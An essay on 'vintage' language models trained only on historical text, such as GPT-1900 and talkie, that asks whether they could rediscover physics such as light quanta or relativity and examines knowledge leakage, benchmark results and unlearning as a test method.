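The base model, which had only been through pretraining, tended to explain the results with classical concepts. With further training, the model sometimes gave better answers, for example suggesting that light comes in definite amounts of energy. Hla doubted that it understood these answers.

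There are good reasons to share his doubt. Newton thought that light consisted of particles, and books repeated and criticised his theory for the next two centuries. A model trained on those books could say something that sounds like quantum theory by combining an old idea with the wording of the prompt. Clifford's speculation about curved space was also in print. To count as a discovery, an answer would have to go further than its sources, for instance by deriving how the colour of light affects the energy of the electrons it knocks out of a metal.

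The prompts also help the model. Physics had many unexplained results in 1900, and someone writing the prompts today knows which ones led to a revolution and that most turned out not to need one. Physicists at the time had some idea which ones mattered, since Kelvin gave a lecture in 1900 about two "clouds" over physics, one of which led to relativity and the other towards quantum theory. But some of the evidence came later. Philipp Lenard found only in 1902 that brighter light releases more electrons from a metal without making them faster. A prompt that includes this result gives the model information no reader had in 1899 and a strong hint that it matters.

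The modern model affected the training as well as the scores. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note in *A Language Model from 1913* that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that a modern language model had written freely. Even if those answers never mention quantum theory, they could teach GPT-1900 a modern way of reasoning about experiments.

Hla has also released a model of the same size with a cutoff of 1905. According to mhla's *GPT-1905*, the model's training text includes about 40 billion tokens, and its knowledge includes Max Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. If both models were given the same prompts and the one with five more years of text was much more likely to produce the idea of light quanta, this would suggest that it was using the physics of the time and not just the wording of the prompt.

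### talkie

Levine and colleagues released a larger vintage model, talkie, in April 2026. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because works published through 1930 are out of copyright in the United States.

The researchers also trained a "modern twin" of the model, which has the same design and used the same amount of computing but learned from web pages. The twin did better on average on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly at basic language understanding and arithmetic. Comparing the two separates the effects of the text from those of size and design, which a comparison with an ordinary chatbot could not do.

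To see how well talkie could anticipate events, the researchers gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions from the *New York Times*'s "On This Day" feature and measured how surprising it found them. The measure is

surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) / (length in bytes)

In ordinary English text, each character is one byte, so an increase of 0.1 in surprise makes a 100-character description about a thousand times less probable. Surprise rose after the cutoff, particularly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

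Some of the rise comes from unfamiliar vocabulary rather than the unpredictability of history. A model trained on texts without the words "Sputnik" or "transistor" will assign a low probability to any sentence containing them, even if it predicted something of the kind. Predictions in plain words would be a better test of foresight, and talkie's are mixed. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that talkie predicted another world war in 1936, but also that the sun would stop shining by 1999. In an exchange with the researchers, it predicted that talking pictures would never replace silent films.

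Learning to program in Python is a cleaner test of how far talkie can go beyond its training text, since neither Python nor a working digital computer existed in 1930. The researchers put several example Python programs in the prompt, asked for a new one, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. Vintage models did far worse than modern ones but improved slowly as they used more computing. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

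Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is possible, but the scoring is generous. A model that gets a problem right only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and it might well try swapping a single sign. The evidence better supports the conclusion that in-context learning works for a kind of text the model has never seen, though only in a very simple form.

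Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. It does not seem to have appeared. They still listed it as a plan on the project's page in September, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), from the same month, describes talkie, which has 13 billion weights, as one of the largest models of its kind. The team estimates that it can eventually collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text.

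### How later knowledge gets in

Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie answered Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his laws. Roosevelt was first elected in 1932, after the model's cutoff. The 13-billion-weight version also has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. These are examples of leakage, in which later knowledge gets into training text meant to exclude it. Leakage occurred even though the researchers had used a program to remove documents containing phrases from after the cutoff.

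A library may have recorded the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction and footnotes to an old one. Scans often include stamps and notices that libraries added later. Some software that turns scanned pages into text is a modern AI model, and Levine and colleagues found that it could insert modern facts into old documents. They used older software instead, which makes more mistakes but has no stored historical facts to insert.

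Luo and colleagues found a less obvious source of post-cutoff information while building TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913. The model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 from publications that started before 1913 and continued after that year. The library's records gave the year each series began, so later volumes passed the filter.

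Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues started with old etiquette books, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude models to rate talkie's answers and to converse with it. After this training, an earlier version of talkie wrote in numbered lists, like a web page. Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring each answer in their training examples to use only words from a particular passage written before 1913, apart from a few common words such as "the" and "this". Modern models still helped to write the questions and choose the examples.

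Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking vintage models about 1,744 historical events from before and after the models' cutoffs. A correct answer had to give the year and some further information.

| Model | Correct before the cutoff | Correct after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| talkie | 34.5% | 0.0% |

These are the versions trained to converse, which could recall much more than the base models. The low rates in the last column aren't strong evidence that the training text is clean. TypewriterLM couldn't correctly describe 94% of the events from before its cutoff, so it could easily have trained on later events without being able to describe them. talkie scored zero on this measure although it has learned about Roosevelt. When the researchers accepted answers without the right year, its rate for events after the cutoff rose to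 0.9%, or about nine events.

Larger models will probably recall more of any leaked text, as they do with the rest of their training data. This complicates Hassabis's test, because the models most able to discover general relativity would also be the most able to use a leaked page about it.

### What a failure would show

If today's vintage models fail to find relativity, that is very little evidence about whether it could have been found from the texts available in 1911. Luo and colleagues gave several of these models multiple-choice science questions from an American school test, on which guessing would score about 25%.

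| Model | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder school questions, so its trouble with quantum theory can be explained without reference to the age of its training texts. The table somewhat understates what these models can do, because the questions are in modern English. On a different test, about how everyday situations continue, rewriting the questions in nineteenth-century prose raised TypewriterLM's score from 36% to 40% and lowered Qwen3-4B's from 66% to 54%.

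Scarce text is a large part of the problem. Llama 3 was trained on almost 60 times as many tokens as talkie. TypewriterLM's developers had only 54 billion tokens and trained the model on them about two and a half times. The texts also contain little science. TypewriterLM's main scientific collection, papers from the Royal Society, makes up 0.13% of its training text, or 70 million tokens, although some of the scanned books deal with science too. Some facts and methods may therefore appear too rarely for the model to retain them.

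Poor scans make old texts much less useful for training. In one sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "emerald green" became "e^merald ^reen". Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, models trained on such text achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on copies typed by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%.

None of these problems would have stopped a person. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through less than 2% of talkie's training text in 60 years. A model that fails for lack of text fails because of how it learns, and the same text might be more than enough for a better learner.

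A vintage model is also less tied to a particular year than a physicist was. TypewriterLM's text runs from 1700 to 1913 and comes mostly from the nineteenth century, so a model "from 1913" was trained on far more outdated physics than new physics. David Duvenaud, one of talkie's developers, says the model can't identify its own cutoff date. Einstein, by contrast, knew which ideas his colleagues had abandoned and which problems they were working on in 1913. Better labelling might help, such as putting the date at the start of each training document.

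*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can represent English writing from particular times and places between 1831 and 1930. Its 866 questions, drawn from 187 texts, require a model to, for example, fill a gap in a letter or write what an Indian historian might have said in the 1920s. Talkie ranked first when models were judged by which answers they assigned high probability. On questions with missing text, it picked the authentic answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin.

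The order reversed when the models had to compose a passage themselves. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 and the conversational version of talkie 32.9, on a scale where real period answers average 90. Astra also sounded closer to the right decade. A judging program dated Astra's writing four years too late on average, and talkie's nearly thirteen years too late.

Underwood and colleagues suggest that knowing what came afterwards may help a writer imitate the past, because it shows how the past differed from later periods. But Astra's skill at imitating 1911 is no use for Hassabis's test, because Astra was trained on later texts.

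### Deleting a discovery from a modern model

Researchers could avoid the weakness of vintage models by starting with a strong modern one and removing its knowledge of the answer. Telling it to pretend that the year is 1911 isn't enough. *Time Machine Experiments* warns that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when its connection to the question is indirect.

Disguising the problem can also fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 20 billion weights had to say which of two competing explanations reinterpreted the evidence. One pair was relativity and Lorentz's theory of the ether, the invisible substance that physicists thought carried light waves. The model was right 87% of the time when it could see the real names, and 48% when the researchers had replaced them, which is no better than chance.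 But it still got relativity right every time, because the expression

1 / √(1 − v²)

is recognisable whatever the letters are called. A researcher who had tested only relativity could have concluded that the model was reasoning about the evidence.

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes removing knowledge from a model's weights. Researchers would choose a result, such as a theorem, and list everything the model could use to reconstruct it, including other wordings, supporting results and chains of reasoning. They would train the model to forget the whole list and check that the knowledge was gone. They would then give the model some basic axioms and tools and ask it to find the result again. A proof checker such as Lean, or hidden tests for a program, would determine whether it had succeeded. Yang suggests starting with a theorem of moderate difficulty or a well-known method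 for finding a word in a long text.

The proposal includes no experiments, and it would be hard to carry out with current methods of making models forget. Models can often recover deleted knowledge after a little further training, which suggests that the methods only hid it. Deletion can also damage other abilities. If the model then fails to make the discovery, researchers need to know whether the discovery was too hard or they had removed some mathematics needed for it. Yang would therefore test the model's unrelated abilities, but deletion is most likely to damage abilities related to the deleted knowledge.

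Deciding what to delete raises another problem. Every theorem follows from its axioms, so deleting everything from which someone could reconstruct it would leave nothing to start from. The researchers have to choose what to keep, and that choice largely determines how difficult the test is. For general relativity, they would have to delete material on black holes, the expansion of the universe and the corrections that satellite navigation needs, along with a good deal of science fiction. Even then, the model would keep a century of later mathematics and physics that developed partly because of the theory. The method looks more promising for a small theorem, which fewer other ideas depend on.

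Vintage models and deletion therefore have nearly opposite faults, and success with both would be more convincing than success with either alone. A third option is to use unsolved problems, as with the mathematical results OpenAI published in 2026. No later answer can leak into the training data, though a solution may turn out to be already in the literature, as happened with the Erdős problems.

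### Models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models are best understood as technologies like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered, rather than as intelligent agents. A market price, for example, summarises what many buyers and sellers know but leaves out most of the detail. A language model similarly produces a useful but incomplete summary of what people have written. On this view, comparing a model's intelligence with Einstein's starts from the wrong idea of what a model is, rather like asking how intelligent a library is.

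The view fits vintage models well. talkie gives people a new way of consulting English print up to 1930, and its prejudices and blind spots are those of the texts. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) summarises a similar argument by the historian Benjamin Breen, that all language models are themselves historical texts.

If so, a model trained in 2026 is also tied to its time. It contains more knowledge than talkie, but its concepts and open problems are those of the early twenty-first century, and people in 2126 may find some of its answers as odd as the lung. Its users are less likely than talkie's to notice this, because they share most of its assumptions.

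A model trained only on old texts can still do more than repeat them. A library can help someone make a discovery by bringing together two facts that no one had connected, and a model can make some of those connections itself. Ogburn and Thomas would have expected many new inventions to come from such combinations.

The comparison with a library is weakest for systems that learn from more than text. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, so its knowledge of Go was not a summary of anyone else's. Language models that train against a verifier also learn from the results of their own attempts. Farrell and colleagues' account therefore describes pretraining better than the training that now follows it. In physics, the equivalent of a verifier is usually an experiment. A model with a cutoff of 1911 could have calculated how much the sun bends starlight, but astronomers would still have had to photograph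 an eclipse to check the result.
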